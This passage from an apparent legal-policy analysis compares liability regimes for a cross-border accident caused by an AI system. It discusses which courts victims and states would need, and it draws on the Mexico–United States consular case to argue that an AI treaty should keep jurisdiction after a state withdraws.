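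| One state answers for all | The same facts, against one defendant | 900 if the treaty names B, otherwise 0 |
| The company pays first | Mostly the amount of the loss | 500 from the insurer and the fund |

V needs courts most under the cautious position, because it must prove carelessness separately against each state and can collect only that state's share. Under the stricter rule, V needs a court with power over just one state at fault, but that state needs another forum to recover what it overpaid. B has the same problem under the third position, where it would pay 900 million and have no court in which to claim back 800 million.

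The fifth position relies mainly on national courts. A court in A must agree to hear claims from V's hospitals or to enforce a judgment from V, and the insurer must pay without a long dispute. International judges would be needed only if the money ran out and governments disagreed about who should supply the rest.

A new treaty could remove much of the difficulty by requiring every member to accept a court's jurisdiction. It would also have to stop states from leaving to avoid a claim. In 2004 Mexico won a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice because American authorities had not told Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate. The next year the United States withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico sue. An AI treaty should therefore let the court rule on any accident that happened before a state left.
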